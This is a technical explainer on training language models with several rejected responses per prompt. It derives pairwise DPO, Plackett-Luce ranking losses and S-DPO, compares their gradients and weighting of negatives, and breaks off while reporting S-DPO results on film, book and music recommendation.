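# Training language models on several rejected responses per prompt: S-DPO and Plackett-Luce ranking losses compared with pairwise DPO

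## Preference pairs, ranked lists and the Plackett-Luce model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt, a response that a human or automated judge preferred, and one that the same judge rejected. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure used to train ChatGPT. Researchers have since developed dozens of variants.

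Standard DPO trains on pairs of responses, but preference data often contain more than two responses per prompt. Labellers frequently see four or more responses to the same prompt, and an online bookshop has a record of the one title a customer bought and the thousands the customer passed over. Pairwise DPO has to reduce such a list to pairs. Other methods put the whole list into one loss term, taken from the Plackett-Luce model, a decades-old model of choice and ranking. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024) proposed the best known of these methods, Softmax-DPO (S-DPO), in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*. S-DPO compares one preferred item with several negatives, which are responses or items that the loss treats as worse than the preferred one. With N negatives, the list has K = N + 1 members.

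Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, distinguish point-wise feedback, which gives each response its own score or a good-or-bad label, from pair-wise feedback, which compares two responses, and list-wise feedback, which ranks several. A list holds more information about a prompt than one pair, but it takes more computation and labelling, and each added negative could be mislabelled. Experiments can test whether the extra information is worth these drawbacks, but they are hard to interpret without understanding the losses, which all start from the same short derivation.

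### From a preference pair to the DPO loss

A language model assigns a probability π(y | x) to each response y that it might give to a prompt x; in this literature the model goes by the name of policy. RLHF begins with a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning on good demonstrations. It fits a separate reward model r(x, y) to human comparisons, then uses reinforcement learning to find a policy that earns high reward without drifting far from its starting point. A frozen copy of the starting model, the reference policy π_ref, marks that point. The objective is

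$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they diverge. The constant β sets how strongly the penalty keeps the policy close to π_ref. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was trained on, and because an unconstrained policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

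This objective has an exact solution. Writing the KL term out as an average and dividing by −β turns the maximisation into

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}\right]$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to one over all responses. Its sum is the partition function, Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β), and dividing by Z(x) gives a proper distribution, π*:

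$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

We now minimise the KL divergence from π to π*, minus log Z(x). Since Z(x) does not depend on π, the best policy is π*.

So the optimal policy takes the reference policy and multiplies up the responses with high reward. The formula is of little direct use, because Z(x) sums over every text the model could possibly write. DPO gets round this by solving for the reward instead:

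$$r(x,y)=\beta\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term, the implicit reward, can be computed from just the probabilities that two models assign to a response. The second term is hard to compute, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt.

What remains is a link between rewards and human choices. The Bradley-Terry model supplies one: the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function. Only the difference of rewards enters, so β log Z(x) drops out. Let π_θ be the policy in training and r̂(x, y) = β log(π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) its implicit reward. With y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one, the negative log-probability of the observed choice is the DPO loss:

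$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

At the first step π_θ equals π_ref, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693, for every pair. The gradient then pushes the probability of y_w up and that of y_l down, with a weight equal to the probability that the current implicit rewards give to the wrong order. A pair that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore contributes almost nothing. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weight.

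In theory, DPO loses nothing by discarding Z(x). Two reward functions that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy, so comparing responses to the same prompt cannot distinguish them. Rafailov and colleagues prove that each class of such equivalent reward functions contains exactly one that has the form of an implicit reward, provided the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability. Their proof covers the whole Plackett-Luce family, of which Bradley-Terry is the two-item case, so it applies to the list methods as well as to pairwise DPO.

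### Choice and ranking under Plackett-Luce

The Plackett-Luce model combines two independent pieces of work. R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, published an axiom about choice in 1959. Guiver and Snelson (2009), in *Bayesian inference for Plackett-Luce ranking models*, explain it with four items, A, B, C and D. The ratio between the chances of choosing A and C does not depend on whether B and D are available. If people pick A 40% of the time and C 20% of the time from the full set, they pick A two-thirds of the time when only A and C remain. The statistician R. L. Plackett started from the order in which horses finish a race. Plackett (1975), in *The Analysis of Permutations*, defined a distribution over all r! orders of r objects with as many as r! − 1 parameters. The Plackett-Luce model used today has one positive parameter per item.

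In preference learning that number is exp(r(x, y)), and the ranking comes about by repeated choice. The judge picks the best response with probability proportional to exp(r), sets it aside, picks the best of the rest by the same rule, and continues until none is left. For K responses in the order y₁, y₂, …, y_K, from best to worst, the probability is

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\succ\cdots\succ y_K\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\exp r(x,y_k)}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}\exp r(x,y_j)}$$

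The last factor is always one, since only one response remains. With K = 2, that leaves exp r(x, y₁)/(exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)), which equals σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), the Bradley-Terry probability. Pairwise DPO is therefore the two-response case of the ranking losses that follow.

Now substitute the expression for the reward in terms of the policy. Every exponential in the product, above and below the line, picks up the same factor exp(β log Z(x)) = Z(x)^β. Within each fraction the factor cancels. The cancellation needs all K responses to answer the same prompt, because Z depends on x, but it places no limit on K. With the implicit reward r̂ in place of r, the loss for a complete ranking is

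$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{\exp \hat r(x,y_k)}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}\exp \hat r(x,y_j)}\right]$$

This is the full-ranking loss, which the older literature on learning to rank calls ListMLE. Rafailov and colleagues derived it in an appendix to the original DPO paper but did not use it in their experiment on film reviews, even though they had ranked lists. They sampled four completions for each of 25,000 openings, scored them with a sentiment classifier, and split each set of four into its six pairs.

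A complete ranking is often more than anyone has. A purchase or a click picks out one winner and leaves the losers unordered. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* treats preference labels in just this way: the 2025 paper models a label that names only the best of K responses as a softmax choice. Chen and colleagues show how the softmax follows from the ranking model. Suppose response p came first and the order of the others is unknown. The probability of that event is the sum over all (K − 1)! rankings that begin with p. Each has the same first factor, and it comes out of the sum:

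$$P(p\text{ first})=\frac{\exp r(x,y_p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp r(x,y_j)}\;\times\sum_{\text{orders of the rest}}p(\text{order}\mid x)$$

The remaining sum adds the Plackett-Luce probabilities of every possible order of the other K − 1 responses, so it equals one. This leaves the softmax probability of p. The negative logarithm of that probability is the top-1 softmax loss, and S-DPO uses this loss with implicit rewards in place of r.

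For example, four responses with rewards 1.0, 0.5, 0 and −0.5 have exponentials 2.718, 1.649, 1 and 0.607, which add up to 5.974. The judge therefore ranks the first response top with probability 2.718/5.974 = 0.455. Among the remaining three, the second response wins with probability 1.649/3.255 = 0.506, and then the third beats the fourth with probability 1/1.607 = 0.622. The product, 0.143, is the probability of the complete order. The five other rankings that begin with the first response have a combined probability of 0.312. Even with evenly spaced rewards, the "correct" order occurs only about one time in seven under the model, so a dataset with one ranking per prompt will contain many that disagree with the underlying rewards.

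### What the model assumes

The same distribution can also be produced by adding random noise to each response's reward and sorting the responses by the resulting scores, a view that helps when comparing losses. Guiver and Snelson report a theorem by Yellott that if the noise is independent and identically distributed across items, the rankings follow Plackett-Luce if and only if the noise has the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve. Gaussian noise gives a different model that violates Luce's axiom. TrueSkill, a system for rating players, uses the Gaussian model successfully on a large online service, so a model can produce useful rankings without satisfying the axiom.

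The axiom can fail for language models when some responses are paraphrases of others. Under Plackett-Luce, two responses with equal reward each have a one-half chance of winning. Adding a paraphrase of the second, with the same reward, lowers the first response's chance to one third. But a labeller who regards the paraphrases as the same answer would still choose the first response half the time. Several samples from one model are often near-copies, and a list loss counts each copy as a separate competitor.

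The axiom also gives the Plackett-Luce model what Guiver and Snelson call internal consistency, meaning that the probability of an order among some items does not depend on which other items were present. One dataset can therefore include lists of different lengths, and four sampled responses can stand in for the endless set that the language model might have written. If a judge ranks only the top few responses, the later factors drop out of the product. Keeping only the first factor gives the top-1 softmax again.

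Fitting such a model by maximum likelihood can fail when data are sparse. In the 2002 NASCAR results that Guiver and Snelson examined, four drivers had come last in every race they entered, and earlier work had to remove them because the standard fitting method does not converge on such data. Two drivers with a single good race each came out at the top of the table. Preference data for language models are even sparser, since a given response usually appears in only one list. Without constraints, training on a single ranking would keep moving the scores apart, because each step makes the observed order slightly more probable. In DPO, one network computes all the scores and training stops after a few passes at most, which presumably limits this effect. Even so, researchers saw overfitting in DPO, and Liu and colleagues describe identity preference optimisation, a variant that drops the Bradley-Terry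 assumption, as a response to it.

### Ways to use a list of K responses

A team with K responses to a prompt can train on them in at least five ways. It can keep one pair and discard the rest. It can apply the ordinary DPO loss to several pairs, either by pairing the winner with each negative (winner-against-each training) or by using every pair whose order the ranking implies (all-pairs training). It can also treat the list as a unit, using the top-1 softmax loss or the full-ranking loss. The table gives each method's loss, summed over its terms, for a list of four responses, both at the start of training, when all implicit rewards are zero, and with the rewards from the worked example.

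| Way to use the list | Label needed | Terms per prompt | Loss at the start | Loss in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair (best and worst) | One better, one worse | 1 | 0.693 | 0.201 |
| Winner-against-each training | The best response | N = 3 | 2.079 | 0.989 |
| All-pairs training | The complete order | K(K − 1)/2 = 6 | 4.159 | 2.250 |
| Top-1 softmax loss | The best response | 1 | 1.386 | 0.787 |
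| Full-ranking loss | The complete order | K − 1 = 3 | 3.178 | 1.942 |

The rows in the last column measure different events, so a smaller number does not mean a better method. The spread still matters when comparing methods, because these losses produce steps of different sizes at the same learning rate and β. Implementations also differ in whether they average or sum over pairs. A reported gain for lists could come partly from an effectively larger step unless the experimenters tuned each method separately.

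Winner-against-each training and the top-1 softmax loss use the same labels but assign them different probabilities. The top-1 probability is 1/(1 + Σ a_j), where a_j = exp(r_j − r_p) for each negative j and p is the preferred response. Multiplying the N separate pairwise probabilities gives 1/Π(1 + a_j), whose denominator expands to 1 + Σ a_j plus positive cross terms. The pairwise product is therefore always lower when N is at least two, and in the example it is 0.372 against 0.455. This is because the preferred response has one noisy score for all its comparisons in a single ranking, so having beaten one rival it is more likely to beat the next, whereas separate pairs draw new noise for each comparison.

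Treating dependent comparisons as independent need not lead to the wrong rewards, but it makes the estimate less efficient. By internal consistency, any two responses from a Plackett-Luce ranking obey Bradley-Terry with the same rewards, so each pair is correct when taken alone. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares the full-ranking loss with the all-pairs method that OpenAI used to fit the reward model for InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model. Both estimates converge on the true reward, and their error bounds shrink with the inverse square root of the number of lists. The full-ranking estimate has the smaller variance when the number of lists is large.

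That is the clearest theoretical argument for lists over pairs, but it rests on narrow assumptions. Zhu and colleagues assume that rankings follow Plackett-Luce and that the reward is a linear function of fixed features, which amounts to training only the last layer of a network. InstructGPT's reward model could adjust its features as well. Their theorem also concerns an explicit reward model, and an accurate reward does not guarantee a good policy. The same paper constructs cases where a policy that simply maximises the maximum-likelihood reward does badly however much data it has, because some responses are too rare in the data. The result also does not favour the top-1 softmax over pairs in general. The top-1 loss covers only the first factor of the full ranking (0.787 of the 1.942 in the example) and ignores the order among the negatives. Where that order is reliable, all-pairs training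 uses information that S-DPO leaves out.

### Datasets and benchmarks

Much of the evidence on chat models comes from one dataset and three tests. UltraFeedback, a public collection from 2023, has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each from a pool of different models, and GPT-4 scored every response for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. List methods can use these scores to rank all four responses, while the common version for pairwise DPO keeps the top-scored response and one of the other three. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, and GPT-4 marks the model's answers from 1 to 10. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult prompts from real users of a public chatbot comparison site, and a judge model compares each answer with that of a fixed baseline model. AlpacaEval 2 does the same for 805 instructions, with GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge. Since judge models tend to favour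 longer answers, AlpacaEval 2 also reports a length-controlled win rate, which uses a regression to estimate how length affects each preference and predict the win rate if both answers were equally long. This correction matters for DPO and its relatives, which often make responses longer, but it does not remove other biases shared by the training scores and the tests. GPT-4 models supplied those scores and usually judge the tests too, so a gain may partly reflect closer agreement with GPT-4's judgements.

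## The S-DPO loss and its gradient

S-DPO is the top-1 softmax loss with implicit rewards, and one rearrangement makes it easy to compare with pairwise DPO. Take a preferred response y_p and N negatives y₁, …, y_N, and let d_i = r̂(x, y_i) − r̂(x, y_p) be a negative's implicit reward minus the winner's. Dividing the top and bottom of the top-1 probability by exp r̂(x, y_p) gives 1/(1 + Σ exp(d_i)), and the negative logarithm of that is the S-DPO loss:

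$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{S-DPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\Big(1+\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{d_i}\Big)\right]$$

A positive d_i means that negative i has a higher implicit reward than the winner. The loss approaches zero only when the winner's implicit reward is much higher than every negative's. With a single negative, the loss is log(1 + exp(d)), which is the pairwise DPO loss. Later work on chat models uses the same loss under the name MNL-PO-Discrete.

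Chen and colleagues write the loss as −log σ(−log Σ exp(d_i)). This equals log(1 + Σ exp(d_i)), because σ(−log S) = 1/(1 + S) for any positive S. In their form, S-DPO is ordinary DPO with the negatives pooled into a single rejected response whose reward is log Σ exp r̂(x, y_i). The pooled reward is at least as high as the highest reward among the N negatives and exceeds it by at most log N. *On Negative-aware Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2025) has the same formula but calls the ratio exp r̂(x, y_p)/Σ exp r̂(x, y_i) a preference distribution. The ratio is the odds of the preferred response and can exceed one, because its denominator includes only the negatives. Applying the sigmoid to the log of the ratio gives a probability.

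The simple form depends on having only one winner. If a customer liked k items, the probability that all k outrank the negatives is a sum over the k! possible orders of those items, or about 3.6 million orders for ten items. *Mult-DPO* (Zhu, Steck and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent sum with 2^k terms, still too many for long lists, and then replaces it with a lower bound that takes less computation. When k = 1, the bound is exact and reduces to S-DPO.

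### An overall weight and a share for each negative

Let S be the sum of the exp(d_i). The derivative of log(1 + S) with respect to d_i is exp(d_i)/(1 + S), which splits into S/(1 + S) times exp(d_i)/S. For one prompt, the gradient is therefore

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,w\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_p\mid x)-\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\Big],\qquad w=\frac{S}{1+S},\quad s_i=\frac{e^{d_i}}{S}$$

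The overall weight w is the probability, under the current implicit rewards, that some negative ranks first. It plays the same role as the weight in pairwise DPO and falls towards zero as the winner's reward rises further above the negatives' rewards. The share s_i is the probability that negative i ranks first, given that the winner does not. The winner's reward cancels from s_i, so the shares are a softmax over the negatives' rewards.

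The shares add up to one, so the upward push on the winner equals the total downward push on the negatives. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, derive the same balance for contrastive learning, which trains a network to pick a matching item, such as an altered copy of a photograph, from a list. They call the loss hardness-aware because it penalises the most confusable negatives most. Chen and colleagues likewise point out that S-DPO gives hard negatives the largest shares without a separate search for them.

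Suppose the winner has an implicit reward of 0.2 and three negatives have 0.5, −0.1 and −1.0. The table compares S-DPO with training on the sum of the pairwise losses between the winner and each negative. "Push" is the size of the loss's derivative with respect to a given negative's implicit reward.

| Negative's reward | d | exp(d) | S-DPO push | S-DPO share | Pairwise loss | Pairwise push | Pairwise share |
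|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.350 | 0.398 | 0.564 | 0.854 | 0.574 | 0.466 |
| −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.741 | 0.218 | 0.310 | 0.554 | 0.426 | 0.346 |
| −1.0 | −1.2 | 0.301 | 0.089 | 0.126 | 0.263 | 0.231 | 0.188 |
| Total | | 2.392 | 0.705 | 1 | 1.672 | 1.231 | 1 |

The S-DPO loss is log(3.392) = 1.221, and the overall gradient weight is 2.392/3.392 = 0.705. Winner-against-each training has a summed loss of 1.672 and pushes the winner up 1.75 times as hard as S-DPO.

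Both methods favour hard negatives, but S-DPO does so more strongly. It pushes the hardest negative 4.5 times as hard as the easiest, compared with 2.5 times for the pairs. Under S-DPO the ratio between two shares is always exp(d_i − d_j), while the sigmoid in the pairwise loss levels off at one. If the winner trails all its negatives badly, every pair gets a push close to one, so the pairwise loss hardly distinguishes between them. If the winner leads by a wide margin, σ(d) is close to exp(d), and both methods divide the push among the negatives in almost the same way. The extra focus on hard negatives therefore matters most on prompts that the model gets badly wrong.

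In S-DPO, the push on each negative also depends on the other negatives. If a fourth negative with a reward of 3.2 is added to the example, it receives 89% of the total push on the negatives, and the push on the negative at 0.5 drops from 0.398 to 0.058. With separate pairs, the push on that negative stays at 0.574 whatever other negatives are in the list. S-DPO's concentration on the fourth response is useful if the model is seriously wrong about it, but if that response is a false negative, one wrong label determines nearly the whole update for that prompt.

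DMPO, a 2024 recommendation method that Zhu and colleagues describe in the *Mult-DPO* paper, pools negatives more simply and gives no preference to hard ones. It compares the winner with the arithmetic mean of the negatives' implicit rewards, so each of the three negatives in the example gets a share of one third. Their mean reward is −0.2, which is 0.4 below the winner's, so the loss is only 0.513 even though one negative has a higher reward than the winner.

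### Bounds on the loss

The S-DPO loss always lies between the largest of the N pairwise losses and their sum. Writing a_i for exp(d_i), the claim is

$$\max_i\,\log(1+a_i)\;\le\;\log\Big(1+\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i\Big)\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log(1+a_i)$$

The left-hand inequality holds because every a_i is positive, so 1 + Σ a_i is at least as large as 1 plus any single term. The right-hand inequality holds because, as in the earlier comparison of top-1 and pairwise probabilities, the product of the factors (1 + a_i) equals 1 + Σ a_i plus positive cross terms. With one negative, all three quantities are equal, and with more than one, both inequalities are strict. In the example, the values are 0.854, 1.221 and 1.672.

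The loss is close to the upper bound, the sum of the pairwise losses, when every negative is well behind the chosen response, because the products of small a_i are then negligible. It is close to the lower bound, the largest pairwise loss, when one negative is far ahead of the other responses. With d values of 5, 0 and 0, for example, the largest pairwise loss is 5.007, S-DPO gives 5.020, and the sum is 6.393. S-DPO therefore behaves like pairwise DPO on all the negatives for prompts the model has learned, and more like pairwise DPO on only the highest-ranked negative for prompts it has not.

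By the lower bound, if a prompt's S-DPO loss is below log 2, then every pairwise loss is too, so the winner has a higher implicit reward than every negative. An average pairwise loss below log 2 does not guarantee this, because low losses on several easy pairs can offset a high loss on a pair where the negative has the higher implicit reward.

### Starting values and fair comparisons

On the first training step, all implicit rewards are zero, so every exp(d_i) is 1 and S = N. The loss therefore starts at log(N + 1) and the overall weight at N/(N + 1), compared with log 2 and 1/2 for pairwise DPO.

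| Negatives N | S-DPO loss | S-DPO push on the winner | S-DPO push on each negative | Summed pairwise loss | Summed pairwise push on the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.386 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 2.079 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.792 | 0.833 | 0.167 | 3.466 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 2.197 | 0.889 | 0.111 | 5.545 | 4.0 |
| 15 | 2.773 | 0.938 | 0.063 | 10.397 | 7.5 |

So loss curves for different values of N are not comparable. With three negatives, the S-DPO loss starts at twice the pairwise DPO loss and has twice as far to fall before it reaches zero. Chen and colleagues plot the validation loss of both methods on music data and find that the S-DPO curve falls faster and further. They conclude that several negatives provide "larger and more meaningful gradients". The gradients are larger by construction, but whether they are more meaningful has to be judged by accuracy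 on held-out choices, which Chen and colleagues also measured.

Subtracting the starting value does not make the comparison fair. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) introduced InfoNCE, a contrastive loss of the same form as S-DPO. It showed that log K minus the loss is a lower bound on the mutual information between context and item, which measures how much the context reveals about which item is the right one. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) stresses that this bound can never exceed log K, however much information there is. The limit is one bit for a pair and four bits for a list with 15 negatives, so a long list can show progress that a pair cannot. A fairer measure uses the same test for every model, such as how often the winner scores above one randomly chosen negative.

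Using the same learning rate for both methods also complicates the comparison. Chen and colleagues trained S-DPO and its ablations, including pairwise DPO, with β = 1 and a learning rate of 0.00001. At the start of training, S-DPO with three negatives puts 1.5 times as much gradient weight on the winner as pairwise DPO does. When all three negatives trail the winner by 2, the overall weight is 0.289 for S-DPO and 0.119 for pairwise DPO, or 2.4 times as much, and the ratio approaches three as the margin grows. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so it would cancel much of a steady difference in scale, but not the change in how the weight varies from prompt to prompt. The shared learning rate could favour either method, depending on whether it is above or below the best value for each.

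Writing S as N times the average of the exp(d_i) shows where the extra push comes from. *BSL* (2023), a study of the softmax loss in recommendation, puts the negatives into this averaged form. For S-DPO it gives

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\hat r(x,y_p)-\log\tfrac{1}{N}\textstyle\sum_i e^{\hat r(x,y_i)}-\log N\Big)$$

The last term counts against the winner and grows with the number of negatives. Against 15 equally strong negatives, the winner needs a lead of log 15, or about 2.7, before the model gives it even odds of coming first. Either of two control experiments would help separate the effect of the information in extra negatives from that of the larger gradient weight, but Chen and colleagues report neither. One would drop the term from S-DPO, so that the loss starts at log 2 and the weight at 1/2 for every N. The other would subtract log 3 from the winner's lead in pairwise DPO,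 which would reproduce the starting loss and weight of S-DPO with three negatives while training on only one.

### How β changes the shares

An exponentiated implicit reward is the ratio π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) raised to the power β. A negative's share is this quantity divided by its sum over all the negatives. If training has doubled the probability of one negative and halved that of another, their shares differ by a factor of 4^β, which is 1.15 at β = 0.1, 4 at β = 1 and 1,024 at β = 5.

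The next table uses the policy from the worked example, with its rewards read as log-ratios at β = 1, and changes only β. The last column, 1/Σ s_i², is a standard measure of how many negatives contribute. It equals N when the shares are equal and 1 when a single negative has the entire share.

| β | Loss | Overall weight | Shares | Effective number of negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.358 | 0.743 | 0.357, 0.336, 0.307 | 2.99 |
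| 1 | 1.221 | 0.705 | 0.564, 0.310, 0.126 | 2.32 |
| 5 | 1.742 | 0.825 | 0.952, 0.047, 0.001 | 1.10 |

A small β therefore weights the negatives almost equally, while a large β puts most of the weight on the hardest one, so that training on three negatives is close to training on a single pair. At the start of training, β has no effect on the weights because all the ratios are one and each negative gets 1/N. Hard negatives get more weight only as the policy moves away from the reference.

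The temperature τ in contrastive learning corresponds to 1/β. Wang and Liu derived the loss at both extremes of τ and trained image models with each. As τ approaches zero, the loss depends only on the hardest negative, and the model trained this way learned nothing useful. As τ grows without limit, every negative gets the same penalty, and the results were well below those of the ordinary contrastive loss. Keeping only the hardest negatives made the equal-penalty loss competitive. This is good evidence that emphasizing hard negatives matters in contrastive learning, although the same benefit can come from how the negatives are selected instead of from the softmax.

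Their experiments also found a drawback to sharp shares. Among photographs, the negatives closest to a given image often show the same kind of object, and a low temperature pushes them away hardest. In recommendation, the counterpart is a book the customer didn't buy but would have enjoyed. If its implicit reward had risen along with that of the book the customer bought, a high β would direct much of the push at it.

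In S-DPO, β also sets how strongly the loss keeps the policy close to the reference, unlike the temperature in contrastive learning. Raising β to sharpen the shares therefore changes that constraint too. A good value for one task also does not carry over to another, because the implicit reward sums log-ratios over all the tokens of a response. An answer of several hundred tokens can drift much further from the reference than a six-token book title, so the same β could give nearly equal shares on titles and a single dominant negative on long answers.

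### Links to recommendation and contrastive learning

Recommender systems learned from clicks and purchases with a loss much like DPO's long before they used language models. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, derived this loss, called Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR), from a Bayesian analysis of the ranking problem. A model gives each user u and item i a score f(u, i), often the inner product of two learned vectors, and the loss for a chosen item p and an unchosen item d is −log σ(f(u, p) − f(u, d)). Replacing the scores with implicit rewards gives pairwise DPO. *PSL* (2024) notes that BPR is a stand-in for the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random positive item outranks a random negative one. Customers see only the top of the ranked catalogue, but AUC counts a mistake at the bottom as heavily as one at the top.

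The softmax loss instead maximises the probability of the chosen item among all items. A catalogue may hold millions of items, so in practice systems use a sampled softmax, whose denominator includes only the chosen item and N random negatives. *SimCE* (2024) presents the sampled softmax as a remedy for BPR's slow convergence and poor solutions, which it attributes partly to using one negative at a time. Replacing the scores in the sampled softmax with implicit rewards gives S-DPO.

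According to Chen and colleagues, the implicit reward matches a recommender's score when the reference policy has learned nothing about recommendation and its distribution over items is roughly uniform. Then β log π_ref(y | x) is about the same for every item and approximately cancels from each d_i, leaving the difference between two values of β log π_θ. Their experiments don't meet this condition, because the reference policy is the supervised fine-tuned model, which has already learned from users' histories which items to recommend.

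With an informed reference, a high implicit reward means that an item has gained probability since the start of preference training, but the model may still be unlikely to recommend it. If, at β = 1, one negative has fallen from a probability of 0.30 to 0.15 and another has risen from 0.001 to 0.002, the second gets four times the share of the first, although the model is still 75 times as likely to recommend the first. Chen and colleagues describe hard negatives as the items that the model is more likely to choose, which is reliably true only when the reference is close to uniform. Similarly, a low loss doesn't guarantee that the winner is more likely than the negative. If the reference gave a negative e⁴ (about 55) times the winner's probability and training has moved their log-ratio by 2 in the winner's favour, the pairwise loss is down to 0.127, but the negative is still 7.4 times as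 likely. After a move of 6, the loss is 0.002 and the winner is well ahead.

The theory of InfoNCE makes it possible to say what S-DPO aims at in general. As van den Oord and colleagues show, the best possible score is proportional to an item's probability as a positive, p₊, divided by its probability as a negative, p₋. Putting S-DPO's score, (π_θ/π_ref)^β, in place of theirs and solving for the policy gives

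$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If β = 1 and the negatives are drawn evenly from the catalogue, so that p₋ is constant, a uniform reference leads to p₊ itself, the same target as the ordinary softmax loss. A reference that has already learned p₊ leads to its square. This keeps the items in the same order but makes the probabilities more extreme, so an item that users choose three times as often as another ends up nine times as likely. If popular items turn up more often as negatives, their higher p₋ lowers their probability. Sampled softmax methods have traditionally corrected for the sampling with importance weights. *Revisiting Recommendation Loss Functions through Contrastive Learning (Technical Report)* (2023) warns that InfoNCE is not a proper estimate of the full softmax loss, though researchers sometimes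 treat it as one.

N does not appear in the formula, so given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, extra negatives would not change the policy that training converges on. They can only help training reach that policy faster or with less noise. Both are possible in real training runs, which make a few passes over limited data.

Chen and colleagues also argue by analogy that since the softmax loss beats BPR when there are many negatives, S-DPO should beat pairwise DPO. The premise holds often but not always. *NDCG-Consistent Softmax Approximation with Accelerated Convergence* (2025) compares BPR and sampled softmax by mean reciprocal rank, which is higher when the first correct item is nearer the top of a list of ten. Sampled softmax scored 0.379 against 0.348 on film ratings and 0.047 against 0.043 on video games, but BPR scored slightly higher on electronics, with 0.0124 against 0.0119.

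Those figures do not show how much of the gain comes from having several negatives and how much from combining them in one softmax. An older experiment on images, in Sohn's *Improved Deep Metric Learning with Multi-class N-pair Loss Objective* (2016), separates the two more closely. Sohn proposed a loss of exactly the form log(1 + Σ exp(d_i)), with similarities between images as the scores, and compared it with a sum of one-against-one losses over the same negatives. On photographs of 333 car models, a network trained with one negative at a time recognised 70.2% of test images, or 83.2% when the training procedure searched for hard negatives. The summed pairs reached 86.8% and the joint loss 88.4%, both with 71 negatives and no search. On flowers, the joint loss reached 85.6% and the summed pairs 84.1%. Most of the improvement over a single negative therefore came from using many negatives,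 and the softmax added about 1.5 percentage points. Sohn's negatives took little extra computation because each image in a batch served as a negative for all the others, whereas a language model has to compute the probability of every negative separately for each prompt.

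## S-DPO tested on film, book and music recommendation

Chen and colleagues tested S-DPO on sequential recommendation, the task of predicting the next item a user will choose from their earlier choices. They used three public datasets: MovieLens for films, Goodreads for books and LastFM for music, where the items are artists. The language model reads the titles in a user's history, then a list of candidates, and must answer with the title of the right one. The experiments follow the set-up of *LLaRA* (Liao, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which gives the example of a user who has watched *Titanic*, *Roman Holiday* and *Gone with the Wind*. The candidates include *Braveheart*, *Batman & Robin* and the correct answer, *Waterloo Bridge*.

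Each list of about 20 candidates contains the correct item and others drawn at random from those the user never interacted with. Hit ratio at 1 is the share of test cases in which the model names the correct item, so random guessing scores about 0.05. Because the model writes free text, it can answer with a title that is not on the list or with nonsense. The valid ratio is the share of answers that name a candidate.

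Meta's open model Llama 2 7B is first trained with supervised fine-tuning on histories and correct titles for at most five epochs (passes over the data). The resulting model serves as the reference policy. Preference training then runs for three more epochs, with the title the user chose as the preferred response and randomly drawn candidates as the negatives. These negatives need no labelling, and an artist picked at random from LastFM's 4,606 is unlikely to suit the user as well as the one the user played next.

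### The headline gains

S-DPO had the highest hit ratio on all three datasets. LLaRA, the system that Liao and colleagues built, came second each time.

| Dataset | User sequences | Items | LLaRA | S-DPO | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 943 | 1,682 | 0.4737 | 0.5263 | 11.10% |
| Goodreads | 6,031 | 4,500 | 0.5292 | 0.6609 | 24.89% |
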